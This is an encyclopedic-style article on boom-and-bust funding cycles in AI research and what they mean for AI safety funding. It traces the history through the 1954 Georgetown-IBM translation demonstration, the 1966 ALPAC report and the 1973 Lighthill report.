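# Boom-and-bust funding cycles in AI research and their effect on safety research

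## What is a boom-and-bust cycle in AI funding?

A funding cycle is a surge of money into a research field followed by a cut large enough to end projects or careers. Since research on artificial intelligence (AI) began in the 1950s, governments, companies and donors have several times raised their spending on it quickly and then cut it back. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply after growing. The phrase became known through a 1984 conference panel where researchers worried that that decade's boom would collapse. AI safety research, which tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, is a smaller and younger field with some funders of its own, and its money has also come in surges.

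A funding cycle can end without an AI winter. American sponsors stopped paying for machine translation, the use of computers to translate between human languages, after a critical report in 1966. That ended a funding cycle, but the historian Thomas Haigh notes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that most histories treat the mid-1960s as a golden age for AI as a whole. Some definitions of a winter require reduced progress as well as lost money, including the one in Pitkäranta and Hyvönen's *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025). But *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) describes how the field kept advancing after the collapse of the late 1980s despite the lack of major funding, so it seems better to treat progress and funding separately.

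### The usual account

Most accounts describe the cycle as a chain of events, each causing the next. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes an apparent breakthrough that leads researchers to predict rapid progress. Governments and companies then invest heavily, progress stalls, and the enthusiasm, funding and jobs dry up.

1. Researchers or their sponsors demonstrate a system to people outside the field. In 1958 the US Navy did this with the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network (a system that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units).
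2. Forecasts follow. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do.
3. Governments and companies pay for research on the strength of the forecasts.
4. The research misses its goals, typically because methods that worked on small, well-chosen examples fail on larger or messier ones.
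5. A critical review appears, often at a sponsor's request. Britain's Science Research Council commissioned the best-known one, which the mathematician James Lighthill wrote and the council published in 1973.
6. Sponsors cut the funding, and projects, laboratories or companies close.

The review occurs less regularly than the other steps. Mitchell's summary of the pattern doesn't include it, and in the 1980s many companies gave up on expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules taken from specialists to a narrow task) because of their own experience with the software.

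Forecasts kept outrunning results even though everyone involved could remember the previous round. The roboticist Hans Moravec's explanation, quoted in Wikipedia's *AI winter*, was that researchers who had promised too much in one proposal felt unable to promise less in the next, so they promised more. Haigh adds a structural reason. Early AI work took place in a handful of laboratories, needed large and expensive computers, and for decades produced little that anyone could sell, so it depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that a spectacular success was close. Historians and researchers disagree about how well this boom-and-bust account fits the record, including whether demonstrations bring in funding and whether disappointment ends it.

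In principle, a boom and bust can happen without a broken promise. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models the market for one technology with three quantities: supply (x), demand (y) and investment (z). A prime marks a rate of change.

x′ = bz − dx

y′ = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

z′ = αxy − cz

The term αxy represents supply meeting demand, or roughly sales. Sales attract investment, which raises supply after a delay. The larger supply uses up demand faster than demand can recover towards its ceiling, u. Sales drop, investment decays at rate c, supply shrinks, and demand builds up again. If investment is too high, supply, demand and investment oscillate. Roman and Bertolotti then connect many technologies in a network, so that growth in one raises the demand ceiling for its neighbours. They find that high investment or strong links between technologies can make the booms and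 busts chaotic, with no regular size or timing.

It is unclear how far the model applies to research. It reproduces boom-and-bust data from trading in non-fungible tokens (tradable digital certificates of ownership). In the model, investment follows sales, which may be true of start-ups and their backers, but ministries and foundations do not set their research budgets that way.

### Who pays, and how fast they can stop

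AI research and AI safety research get money from four sources: government contracts and grants, corporate investment, philanthropy, and the internal budgets of AI companies. Different people control each source, and some can withdraw their money faster than others.

A legislature sets the total amount of government funding, and agency officials usually choose the recipients, sometimes with great freedom. In the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and according to Haigh it supported well-connected groups without holding formal competitive reviews or asking for specific deliverables. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran its computing office, had taught at MIT before working for a military contractor and then joining ARPA. He funded MIT generously and later rejoined its faculty.

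Government funding can end abruptly, as it recently has in the United States, despite its reputation for being slow to start and slow to stop. In *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the transcript of a 1984 panel, Ron Ohlander of DARPA said that government funding is hard to start but tends to continue for a while once it has started. The federal grant rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, let an agency end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", to the extent that the law allows. *Trump Cut Their Education Grants. Here's What Happened Next* (Lieberman, 2026) describes how a professor at Georgia State University opened an email late in the evening of February 10, 2025, that ended her federal teacher-training grant immediately. She could guarantee the 23 employees paid from the grant only one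 more day of pay. Grants in other fields could be ended the same way.

The agency that awarded a grant does not always decide whether to terminate it. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* quotes a May 2025 message from an affiliate of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, who was then working at the National Science Foundation (NSF). He wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of grants to terminate.

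The law on terminating active grants remains unsettled. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed letting agencies terminate them at any time on the basis of agency priorities. In July a federal court in Massachusetts held that agencies may not end awards solely because of priorities they adopted after making them, but the ruling did not restore any money, according to National Law Review's *No Take-Backs* (2026). The NSF had planned to align its own grantmaking with the White House proposal but dropped the plan in November, at least for now, according to van Deelen's *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026).

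Corporate investment is the money companies and outside investors put into AI in the hope of a return. Executives, boards and venture capital funds decide how much to invest, and they can stop as soon as they lose confidence. A start-up that fails to raise its next round can still operate on the money it already holds, and the time this gives it is called its runway. Whole markets can also disappear quickly. According to Wikipedia, the half-billion-dollar industry in specialised AI workstations disappeared within one year, 1987.

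When companies pull back from AI, they can also put public funding at risk. Roger Schank of Yale told the 1984 panel that large companies were filling their new AI groups with people who had little training in the field. He expected that when those groups disappointed, company presidents would complain about AI to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, well above the ARPA staff who understood the research.

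Philanthropic money comes from individual donors and from foundations, where trustees and programme staff decide what to fund. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field. Donors don't answer to voters or customers, so they can support work that nobody else will fund. But if one donor has a change of mind or loses wealth, a small field can lose a large part of its income. Donors usually withdraw by not renewing a grant, which leaves the recipient with whatever remains of the current one.

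Investors determine roughly how much money an AI company has, but its executives decide how much of that goes to a safety team, as salaries and computing time, rather than to products or larger models. An internal team usually has no grant agreement to protect it, so managers can reassign its staff or computers within days. Outsiders may learn of the change only when people leave.

### Why funding figures mislead

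Published totals often mix commitments, which are promises of money to a recipient, with disbursements, which are actual payments and can come years later. According to Wikipedia, Japan's trade ministry "set aside" $850 million in 1981 for its Fifth Generation project, an attempt to build computers that could converse and reason, and the American response, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, had spent $100 million by 1985. The first figure is a plan for a whole project and the second is a partial record of payments, so the more than eightfold difference between them is not a reliable measure of how much more Japan invested.

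In the US, a congressional authorization permits spending, but the money comes only with a separate appropriation. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, complains of authorization bills that imposed obligations on the NSF without providing the funds. An authorized sum reported in a headline may therefore never reach researchers.

Inflation distorts comparisons between episodes. American spending on machine translation before the 1966 report was about $20 million, according to Wikipedia. Japan's $850 million programme appears more than forty times as large, but US consumer prices nearly tripled between 1966 and 1981, so the adjusted ratio is about fifteen.

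The hardest problem is deciding what to count as AI research. In the 2000s, many researchers worked on the Semantic Web, a plan to add machine-readable meaning to web pages so that programs could reason about them. The work drew on logic and knowledge representation, both central to traditional AI, but the standard classification of computer science files it under information systems. In *Semantic Web and Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen combined sixteen published charts of AI history, rescaling each to run from −10 (coldest) to +10 (hottest). The result shows 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none of the charts mentions the Semantic Web. The comparison covers how people have drawn AI history and includes no budget data, but it shows that a body of research can be left out of that history because of its label.

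Researchers have also had reasons to change the label themselves. Mitchell recalls being advised to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications in 1990. According to Wikipedia, many people in the field in the mid-2000s called their work machine learning, informatics or intelligent systems, partly because the new names helped them win funding. A European Union programme, for example, offered €193 million for "Cognitive Systems" research in 2007–2008. Some of the measured fall in AI funding therefore probably reflects renaming, though nobody seems to have established how much. The field's boundaries are still unclear, and *NLP Meets the World* (2025) observes that researchers do not agree on where AI ends and natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) begins.

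The term "AI safety" is at least as loosely defined. Training a model to follow instructions reliably reduces one kind of risk and also improves a product, so an accountant could book the cost as either safety or product development. A total for safety spending that includes such work may be many times larger than one that counts only research with no commercial use, and both totals are defensible.

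### Where AI safety research fits

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Much of it is technical. Alignment researchers try to make systems pursue what their developers and users intend, interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and evaluators test what a system can do and when it misbehaves. Other researchers work on governance, which covers the laws, standards and institutions that might limit dangerous uses. Capability research, by contrast, aims to make systems able to do more.

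Funding for AI safety research may rise and fall with AI funding overall. If AI companies pay for much of the safety work, or if its main donors hold their wealth in AI shares, a market crash would reduce both. An impressive demonstration could raise both by persuading investors that the technology is valuable and donors that it is dangerous.

But safety funding and overall AI funding could also move in opposite directions. Roman and Bertolotti recommend counter-cyclical funding for AI, which rises when other funding falls. A government or foundation that applied the idea to safety would spend more during a bust. A boom can also reduce what a safety budget buys, because companies compete to hire the same people. Basic AI research had this problem in the 1980s. Schank told the 1984 panel that an ARPA representative had complained to him that the agency had more research money than researchers.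 Companies were offering developers enormous sums, and ARPA could not raise salaries to compete.

The connection might also be weak. A donor whose fortune comes from another industry can lose it while AI prospers, and a government agency can drop a programme after an election regardless of the AI market. The pattern will depend mostly on who the funders are and where their money comes from.

### The episodes and their disputed dates

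| Episode | Money grew | Money fell | Main payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | From 1954 | After 1966 | US government agencies |
| The 1970s cuts | 1960s | About 1973–74; earlier in some accounts | US defence agencies, British government |
| Expert systems | Early 1980s | From about 1987 | Companies, DARPA, Japanese and European governments |
| The boom since 2012 | From about 2012 | No general collapse by late 2026 | Mostly companies and investors |

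Sources disagree about when the winters began and ended. For the 1970s winter, *A brief history of AI* (2021) puts the major cuts in the late 1960s and says the winter lasted until the 1980s. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) puts its start in the second half of the 1970s, and *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* dates it from 1974 to 1980. Haigh denies that the field as a whole had a winter in that decade.

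Sources also disagree about the dates of the later winter. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* dates it from the mid-1980s to the end of the decade, which is hard to reconcile with Wikipedia's figure of more than a billion dollars in corporate AI spending in 1985. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* dates it from 1987 to 1993. In Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh describes a two-decade slump and notes that by 2010 English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak, and that the rate was still falling.

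Writers disagree partly because they are dating different things. Changes in an agency's budget, company failures and shifts in a phrase's popularity may happen in different years. Agreement between sources is also weak evidence for a date. Haigh suspects that the idea of a 1970s winter owes more to online summaries than to scholarly history. If so, many of the matching dates may have been copied from one source to another.

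## How did machine translation gain and lose its funding, 1954–1966?

Grants for machine translation (MT) did not follow the usual dates for its boom, which run from a public demonstration in 1954 to a critical report in 1966. The US Navy was already paying for MT research by 1953, the university behind the demonstration apparently waited more than two years for its first large grant, and several groups had closed before the report appeared.

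Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation suggested translating by computer in 1947, and his 1949 memorandum prompted research at several American universities. The researchers held their first conference at MIT in June 1952. No computer had yet translated a sentence, but Hutchins reports in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that Duncan Harkin, a Defense Department official at the meeting, already expected his department and probably other agencies to have money for projects.

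### The demonstration of 7 January 1954

Leon Dostert, who directed Georgetown University's language institute, went to the MIT conference as a sceptic and left believing that a small working experiment would be more useful than further theory. He had organised the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials with equipment donated by IBM, and he was a friend of the company's head, Thomas J. Watson. Watson agreed to collaborate on the experiment. Paul Garvin, a Georgetown linguist who knew Russian, worked out the dictionary and rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them.

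They showed the result to reporters at IBM's New York headquarters. The computer, an IBM 701, cost $15,000 a month to rent and covered about the area of a tennis court. Its dictionary had 250 entries, counting stems and endings separately, and its grammar had six rules. An operator who knew no Russian punched each sentence onto a card in Latin letters, and the machine printed an English version within seconds. The team had selected just over 60 sentences, mostly short statements about chemistry such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." The reporters preferred the dozen or so on general subjects, including "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

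The New York Times and other major papers put the story on their front pages the next day, and provincial papers and popular magazines followed. One headline read "Robot brain translates Russian into King's English". Many papers copied IBM's press release, which contained Dostert's forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence", machine translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact." He also told reporters that a vocabulary of 20,000 words would need 100 rules.

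Dostert cautioned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English book out at the other, and he called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. Newspapers generally mentioned the experiment's tiny vocabulary, but very few repeated the press release's warning that converting even a small segment of two languages took two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating a guided missile's flight.

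### How the program chose "angle"

The dictionary listed some Russian words whole and split others into a stem and an ending. Each item had a code for the rule that applied to it and at most two English translations. Some items also had codes that the rules for neighbouring items checked.

Hutchins reconstructs how this worked for the Russian phrase *vyelyichyina ugla* ("magnitude of angle"), given here in Georgetown's Latin spelling. The dictionary split *ugla* into the stem *ugl-*, which could mean "coal" or "angle", and the ending *-a*.

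| Item | English options | Code for its own rule | Codes for other rules to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ugl-* | 1. "coal"; 2. "angle" | 121 | 25 |
| *-a* | 1. "of"; 2. nothing | 131 | 222 and 25 |

1. The word *vyelyichyina* has a single translation, so the program copies out "magnitude".
2. At *ugl-*, code 121 makes the program check the next item. Code 221 there would select option 1, "coal", and code 222 selects option 2. The ending *-a* carries 222, so the program selects "angle".
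3. At *-a*, code 131 makes the program check the preceding item for code 23. If it found 23, it would print nothing for the ending and keep the word order. The stem *ugl-* carries 25, so the program selects "of" and reverses the order of the two items.
4. The output is "magnitude of angle".

The Russian words *ugla* ("of angle") and *uglya* ("of coal") can be told apart by their spelling, and become ambiguous only when someone reduces them to the same stem. Newsweek nevertheless reported that Garvin had worked out rules of context for interpreting the ambiguous root. The word *luk* is harder because it can mean either "onion" or "bow" with the same spelling. Ten years later, two other systems translated an article on space biology that listed onions among the plants in an experiment, and both printed "onion/bow", leaving the choice to the reader. Samples of these translations appear in the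 National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966), the critical report that supposedly ended the boom.

### Why the sentences proved so little

Garvin wrote many of the codes to make particular sentences come out right. The verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears", "is", "constitutes" and several other things. He allowed "appears" and "constitutes", and a code in the item before the verb determined which one the program used. The name Vladimir carried the code for "appears", which gave "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning." Nouns such as "law" and "understanding" carried the code for "constitutes". Russian can also use this verb in "Vladimir is the director", which the program would have begun with "Vladimir appears" until someone rewrote the codes.

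In "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", the subject of the verb is "science", but the program used "compounds" as its cue because that word stood next to the verb. Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery".

The sentences also avoided most of what makes Russian hard to translate into English. They were all statements, without negatives or subordinate clauses, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no articles, so a translator has to decide where English needs "the" or "a", but the sample very rarely required that decision. The program had no information about which words were nouns or verbs.

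Garvin later argued that the program could translate any sentence within its narrow specifications once the dictionary contained the words. Hutchins accepts this for the chemistry sentences, which followed a few fixed patterns, but not for the general ones that had impressed the reporters. He doesn't consider the demonstration a fraud, since the program did run and produce the output. It was also the first machine translation on a commercial computer.

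Sponsors needed to know how fast the work would grow as the vocabulary did. Dostert's 100 rules might have been enough if each new word needed a few codes, but the work would grow much faster than the dictionary if each new word also meant changing the codes of words that could appear next to it. Sponsors could not tell which was the case from a vocabulary chosen to fit 60 sentences. When their full-scale project began, Georgetown's own researchers examined the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

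### Who paid for the research

Hutchins believes that attracting funds probably mattered more to Dostert than the experiment itself, and that Dostert succeeded in attracting them. Dostert was a friend of Allen Dulles, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which became Georgetown's main sponsor. The project grew to more than twenty researchers, in four groups with competing methods.

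The earliest Georgetown grant in the government accounts dates from June 1956, almost two and a half years after the demonstration, and combined $65,000 from the CIA with $35,000 from the NSF. Hutchins describes the CIA money as the immediate result of the demonstration, so either the accounts omit some earlier money or "immediate" is too strong.

In its 1966 report, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the National Academy of Sciences had set up, counted $19.8 million in machine translation funding over about ten years. The Air Force paid $9.6 million, the NSF $6.6 million, the Army and the CIA about $1.3 million each, and the Navy just under $1 million. The committee did not say who received the military money, apart from some that passed through the NSF. The other grants went mostly to eight groups.

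| Group | Years of recorded support | Total, excluding conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown University | 1956–1963 | $1.73 million |
| University of Pennsylvania | 1956–1964 | $1.36 million |
| Harvard University | 1958–1964 | $1.26 million |
| MIT | 1954–1964 | $0.91 million |
| University of California, Berkeley | 1958–1964 | $0.72 million |
| University of Texas | 1961–1964 | $0.61 million |
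| Ramo-Wooldridge and its successor companies | 1961–1964 | $0.56 million |
| Wayne State University | 1963–1965 | $0.44 million |

The agencies raised and cut their spending at different times. Air Force spending rose from $400,000 in fiscal 1956 to $1.5 million in 1959, then fell to $561,000 by 1962. It reached just over $2 million in 1964, perhaps because the Air Force's translation service at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio became fully operational that year, and dropped to $680,000 in 1965. CIA support for Georgetown ended in March 1963. The NSF increased its awards in most years, from under $20,000 in 1954 to about $1.5 million in 1964.

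The Air Force's spending therefore first peaked at about the time Dostert's three-to-five-year forecast ran out. Air Force officials evidently did not treat the forecast as a deadline. Hutchins thinks American sponsors in general were too generous and asked too few questions.

The demonstration probably did bring money forward. MIT received its first recorded MT grant in October 1954, and within two years new groups had started work in the United States, Britain and Italy. The demonstration also had an effect in the Soviet Union. Dimitrij Panov, who directed the Institute of Scientific Information there, apparently saw the system at IBM in early 1954. His survey of the prospects for MT that October prompted the KGB to support the research.

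ALPAC rounded its total to the familiar $20 million. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, argues that American agencies spent nearer $12–13 million on MT research in the United States. He would remove these items:

- $35,033 for conferences and $59,000 for ALPAC itself;
- $101,250 for a research unit in Cambridge, England;
- $1,362,200 for Zellig Harris's work at the University of Pennsylvania, which even at the time people did not regard as directly related to MT;
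- perhaps as much as two thirds of the Air Force money, which he believes paid for the development of computer equipment.

The items with exact figures add up to only about $1.6 million. The remaining $5–6 million of the reduction depends on the Air Force estimate, which the committee's accounts do not break down. The lower total seems plausible but is less certain than the higher one. ALPAC warned that other estimates were possible because each sponsor had decided for itself what to count as MT research.

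### What ALPAC asked

The sponsors requested the review themselves. In October 1963 NSF director Leland Haworth asked the National Academy of Sciences for an advisory committee on behalf of his agency, the Defense Department and the CIA. John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee, which first met in April 1964. Two members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on MT and become disillusioned with its progress.

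The committee held that a sponsor could justify supporting the research either because the field was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the sponsor's mission, or because the work clearly promised to cut costs soon, improve performance substantially or meet an operational need. It concluded that the agencies had mostly paid for practical reasons, so it first asked whether the government was short of translations.

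The committee found no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the federal employment office in Washington, which had no current requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent work to specialists who worked from home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee also asked 45 information facilities whether a lack of translators had limited their work. Of the 25 that replied, nine clearly said yes, and seven of those nine blamed a lack of authorised posts, which better software would not have fixed.

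Translation was also a small expense for the government, at about $13 million a year. By the committee's count, a decade of MT research had cost more than a year of translation. The committee noted that a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less.

### Cost and delay

ALPAC examined the Air Force's working translation service, in which a computer produced a rough translation from Russian and human editors corrected it. This cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, excluding overheads and equipment. The Air Force's own human translators cost $40 and its outside contractors $33. JPRS charged about $22, and experts judged its translations better than the Air Force's edited machine output.

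The machine service was also slow, taking 109 days for an average document and 44 for a high-priority one. Contractors took about 75 days for a document of average length, and JPRS guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. Editing and reassembling the pages made up over 70% of the machine service's cost, while preparing the text for the computer accounted for 11%. An automatic print reader would therefore have saved little by the mid-1960s, although reporters in 1954 had expected such devices to remove the main bottleneck.

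An agency could avoid the editing by giving its analysts the raw output. Two attempts had failed to satisfy the readers. The committee nevertheless worked out when it might pay, using this formula for the saving on each 1,000 Russian words:

S = C_H − C_M − WN(T_M − T_H)

C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is a reader's hourly cost to the agency, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours each reader needs for the machine and human versions. The committee used $21.60 for JPRS, $7.63 for the machine and $10 for an hour of a reader's time. It assumed 0.16 hours to read 1,000 words of machine output and 0.08 hours for a human translation. The formula then becomes:

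S = 13.97 − 0.80N

Machine output therefore saves money only when a translation has 17 or fewer readers. One agency routinely made 175 copies of about 90% of its translations, and at that number machine output loses more than $100 per 1,000 words.

The calculation rests on two questionable assumptions. The first is that every copy has a reader who finishes it, although elsewhere the committee worried about translations that nobody read. The second is that raw output takes twice as long to read. The National Academy of Sciences report also cites a study by the American Institutes for Research in which readers of the Air Force's raw output were only 21% slower. With that figure, the break-even point moves to somewhere between 65 and 85 readers, depending on whether "slower" refers to time or speed. But the same readers scored 25–29% lower on comprehension, which the formula doesn't include.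 That result is stronger evidence against unedited output than the reading-time calculation.

### Carroll's evaluation

The doubled reading time came from an experiment by the psychologist John B. Carroll, a member of the committee. He used six English translations, three by people and three by computers, of a Russian book about machines and thought. He selected 144 sentences at random from four passages. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and eighteen English speakers who could read scientific Russian rated the translations. No rater saw more than one translation of the same sentence.

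The raters scored each sentence for intelligibility on a nine-point scale, from hopelessly unintelligible to perfectly clear. To measure accuracy, Carroll had them study the translation, then read the original or a careful English version of it, and score how much the second text added. A high score meant that the translation had lost or distorted the meaning.

The undergraduates gave the best translation, a published human one, an average of 8.30 out of 9 for intelligibility. Readers took about twice as long over the raw machine output as over human translation. Carroll had them time themselves while reading and rating single sentences in random order, so the difference may be smaller for someone reading a whole article on a familiar subject.

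The evidence on editing machine output was more mixed than the committee's summary suggests. Hutchins points to an appendix in which translators tried it. Eight found it harder than ordinary translation, six about the same and eight easier. In the main text, the committee instead quoted at length a physicist who had spent at least as much time editing as he would have spent translating.

### What ALPAC recommended

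The committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Its members still thought it wise to continue the research "in the name of science", but not in the hope of any foreseeable practical improvement.

The 1966 ALPAC report recommended that government agencies fund two areas. The first was computational linguistics, the study of language with the help of computers, which agencies should support as a science and not judge by its usefulness to translators. The second was practical work on translation, such as ways to measure quality, faster methods for human translators, better reference works, and comparisons of different computer aids.

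Some people at the National Academy of Sciences feared that sponsors would read the report as a reason to cut both fields, so the academy's science policy committee asked Pierce how much money computational linguistics needed. The committee's chairman, Harvey Brooks, forwarded Pierce's answer in a letter of July 1966, which the academy printed at the front of the report. Pierce wanted $600,000 to $700,000 a year for each of four or five centres, or $2.5–3 million a year in all, preferably from the NSF. He wrote that small experiments and miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past".

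That was more than the roughly $2 million a year the agencies had spent on MT and related work. Pierce was therefore proposing to increase the funding and move it to a different kind of research. But Brooks's committee passed on the figure only as information, without weighing it against the NSF's other programmes.

### Was the comparison with 1954 fair?

ALPAC printed recent output from four systems that had translated the same Russian article on space biology. A system in Italy based on Georgetown's work translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". The Air Force's system translated the Russian for the cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". The committee then printed eleven sentences from the Georgetown-IBM experiment and remarked that this older output was more readable.

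Hutchins objects that the comparison was unfair. The later systems translated a text nobody had prepared for them, without additions to their dictionaries, and two of the four were still prototypes. The 1954 program only had to translate sentences its designers had chosen. Its better output is therefore not evidence that the field had gone backwards.

He is right about that, but he overstates the case by claiming that the committee failed to acknowledge how artificial the demonstration was. The committee described the 1954 text as "simple, or selected" and the early results as "deceptively encouraging", and in a footnote it dismissed such experiments as having no practical significance. The comparison was still misleading, since a hurried reader could easily take it as proof of decline. The committee based its practical conclusions on translator supply, costs, delays and reading tests, so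 they would stand without the comparison.

His complaint about the scope of the inquiry seems more serious. ALPAC considered only the American government's need to read Russian. A government with plenty of cheap Russian translators had little use for MT in the 1960s, but a company selling in ten countries might have had more.

### Did the report end the field?

Several projects ended before ALPAC published its report, including those at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, although the NSF gave Harvard another $240,500 for language work that June. Georgetown, whose results ALPAC singled out for criticism, had received no funding since 1963. The agencies asked for the review about half a year after the CIA's support for Georgetown ran out, so their doubts probably led to the report as well as resulting from it.

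Other groups outlasted it, with Wayne State continuing until 1972 and Texas until 1975. The Texas project revived in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had MT projects, and named Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. Including Georgetown does not necessarily contradict Hutchins, because a group can continue some work without new grants.

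The ALPAC report still made a difference. The NSF's awards were rising in 1964, when Berkeley, MIT, Pennsylvania, Texas and the Bunker-Ramo company each received more than $150,000, and no comparable growth followed the report. Hutchins also describes a lasting effect on MT's reputation, with researchers keeping quiet about their interest in it for years. ALPAC probably confirmed a retreat that some sponsors had already begun, and then made it hard for anyone to start again.

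### What survived

The committee still approved of computational linguistics and credited MT research with much of the recent progress in linguistics. Ten years earlier, most linguists had believed that ordinary sentences were rarely grammatically ambiguous. Parsing them by computer revealed many possible structures that people had overlooked.

Computer aids for human translators did well too. At a West German military agency in Mannheim, translators underlined the technical terms they wanted help with, and a computer printed a glossary for that document. In a small test, translators took 66% more time on average without the glossary and made a third fewer errors with it. The European Coal and Steel Community in Luxembourg ran a similar service that also printed each term in example sentences. That service developed into Eurodicautom, a large European terminology database.

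One line of fully automatic translation also survived. Peter Toma left the Georgetown project in 1962 and founded Computer Concepts, whose output was among the four samples ALPAC printed. Its system was a precursor of Systran, which became a widely used commercial translation program.

Research continued in Europe and Japan, but Hutchins estimates that the US government provided no substantial funding for some twenty years. The signs of recovery he cites, a 1992 report on Japanese MT and new support from ARPA, came about 25 years after ALPAC.

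## Why was AI research cut in the 1970s?

British and American sponsors both cut AI research in the 1970s, for largely different reasons. Britain's main research council lost confidence in the field after a hostile review. In the United States, Congress and then new managers at ARPA wanted defence research in every field to serve military needs. Neural-network research had been losing American support since the mid-1960s, so its decline needs a separate explanation.

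### Who wanted the Lighthill report

The Science Research Council (SRC) was the main sponsor of scientific research in British universities. Britain's two main AI groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex. Donald Michie directed the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at Edinburgh.

In September 1971 the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow. Lighthill had never worked on AI. The council said it chose an outsider because it was receiving more and more applications from a field that crossed several disciplines, and wanted an independent view. Lighthill spent about two months on the survey, and his expenses came to £491.40 for 39 days' work.

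Lighthill's review was less independent than it looked. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses Lighthill's and Michie's private papers to show that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) connects this to the price of the American computers that Edinburgh and Sussex both wanted, which seems to have worried the council. Michie wanted a PDP-10 because the big American laboratories wrote their AI software for it.

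The council also had a more favourable opinion from a panel of computer professionals advising its Computing Science Committee. In a review the council published in 1972, the panel recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence.

None of this means that Lighthill wrote what he was told to. Agar argues that Lighthill's criticisms followed from his career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Lighthill had delayed his founding paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. Flowers may have influenced the report more by choosing Lighthill than by anything he told him afterwards.

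### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill finished the survey in 1972, and the council published it the next year as the *Lighthill Report*, along with four replies (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He divided AI research by its long-term purpose.

| Category | Purpose | Lighthill's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | Replace people in particular tasks, such as reading print or assembling products | Some respectable results, fewer than researchers had hoped |
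| B: building robots | Imitate human abilities, such as coordinating hand and eye, in simplified settings | Very disappointing |
| C: computer-based study of the central nervous system | Model the brain and mind, and compare the models with experiments | Some respectable results, mostly of use to psychology |

Lighthill used "robots" to cover chess programs and programs that solved puzzles or discussed a table top covered with toy blocks, as well as machines with arms and cameras. He thought the only serious justification for this work was that it supplied ideas to automation and brain science, and so held the field together. He thought it was failing to do this, and he doubted that AI was a valid field. He expected automation research to merge with engineering, and brain modelling with psychology and biology, over the next 25 years.

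Michie had drawn a similar picture in his 1964 report on computing to the council. It was a dumbbell with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Agar thinks the resemblance is too close to be a coincidence.

### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill blamed many of the disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, the very rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets larger. Suppose a program looks for a proof by trying rules one after another. If it can apply b rules at each step and the proof has d steps, the number of sequences is:

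N = b^d

If any of ten rules can be applied at each step, a five-step proof has 100,000 possible sequences and a ten-step proof has ten billion. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time, because each step multiplies the number of sequences by ten. Lighthill therefore didn't expect faster computers to make general-purpose methods practical.

The programs that did work used a lot of human knowledge about a particular subject. One of Lighthill's examples was DENDRAL, which used detailed knowledge of chemistry to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. He also admired Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which held a typed conversation about blocks on an imaginary table. But that conversation was slow, despite a large computer and very sophisticated programming, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat attempts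 to extend the method to a much wider subject.

John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He also rejected the idea that a program fails if people have to supply its knowledge. Nobody yet knew how to represent general knowledge of the world in a computer, and he thought researchers had to make progress on that before programs could acquire much knowledge for themselves.

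Lighthill's forecasts had mixed success. He reported a general view that broad systems able to learn from a large body of knowledge would not arrive in the twentieth century, and they didn't. He also considered machine recognition of handwriting "completely out of reach", but banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques by the 1990s.

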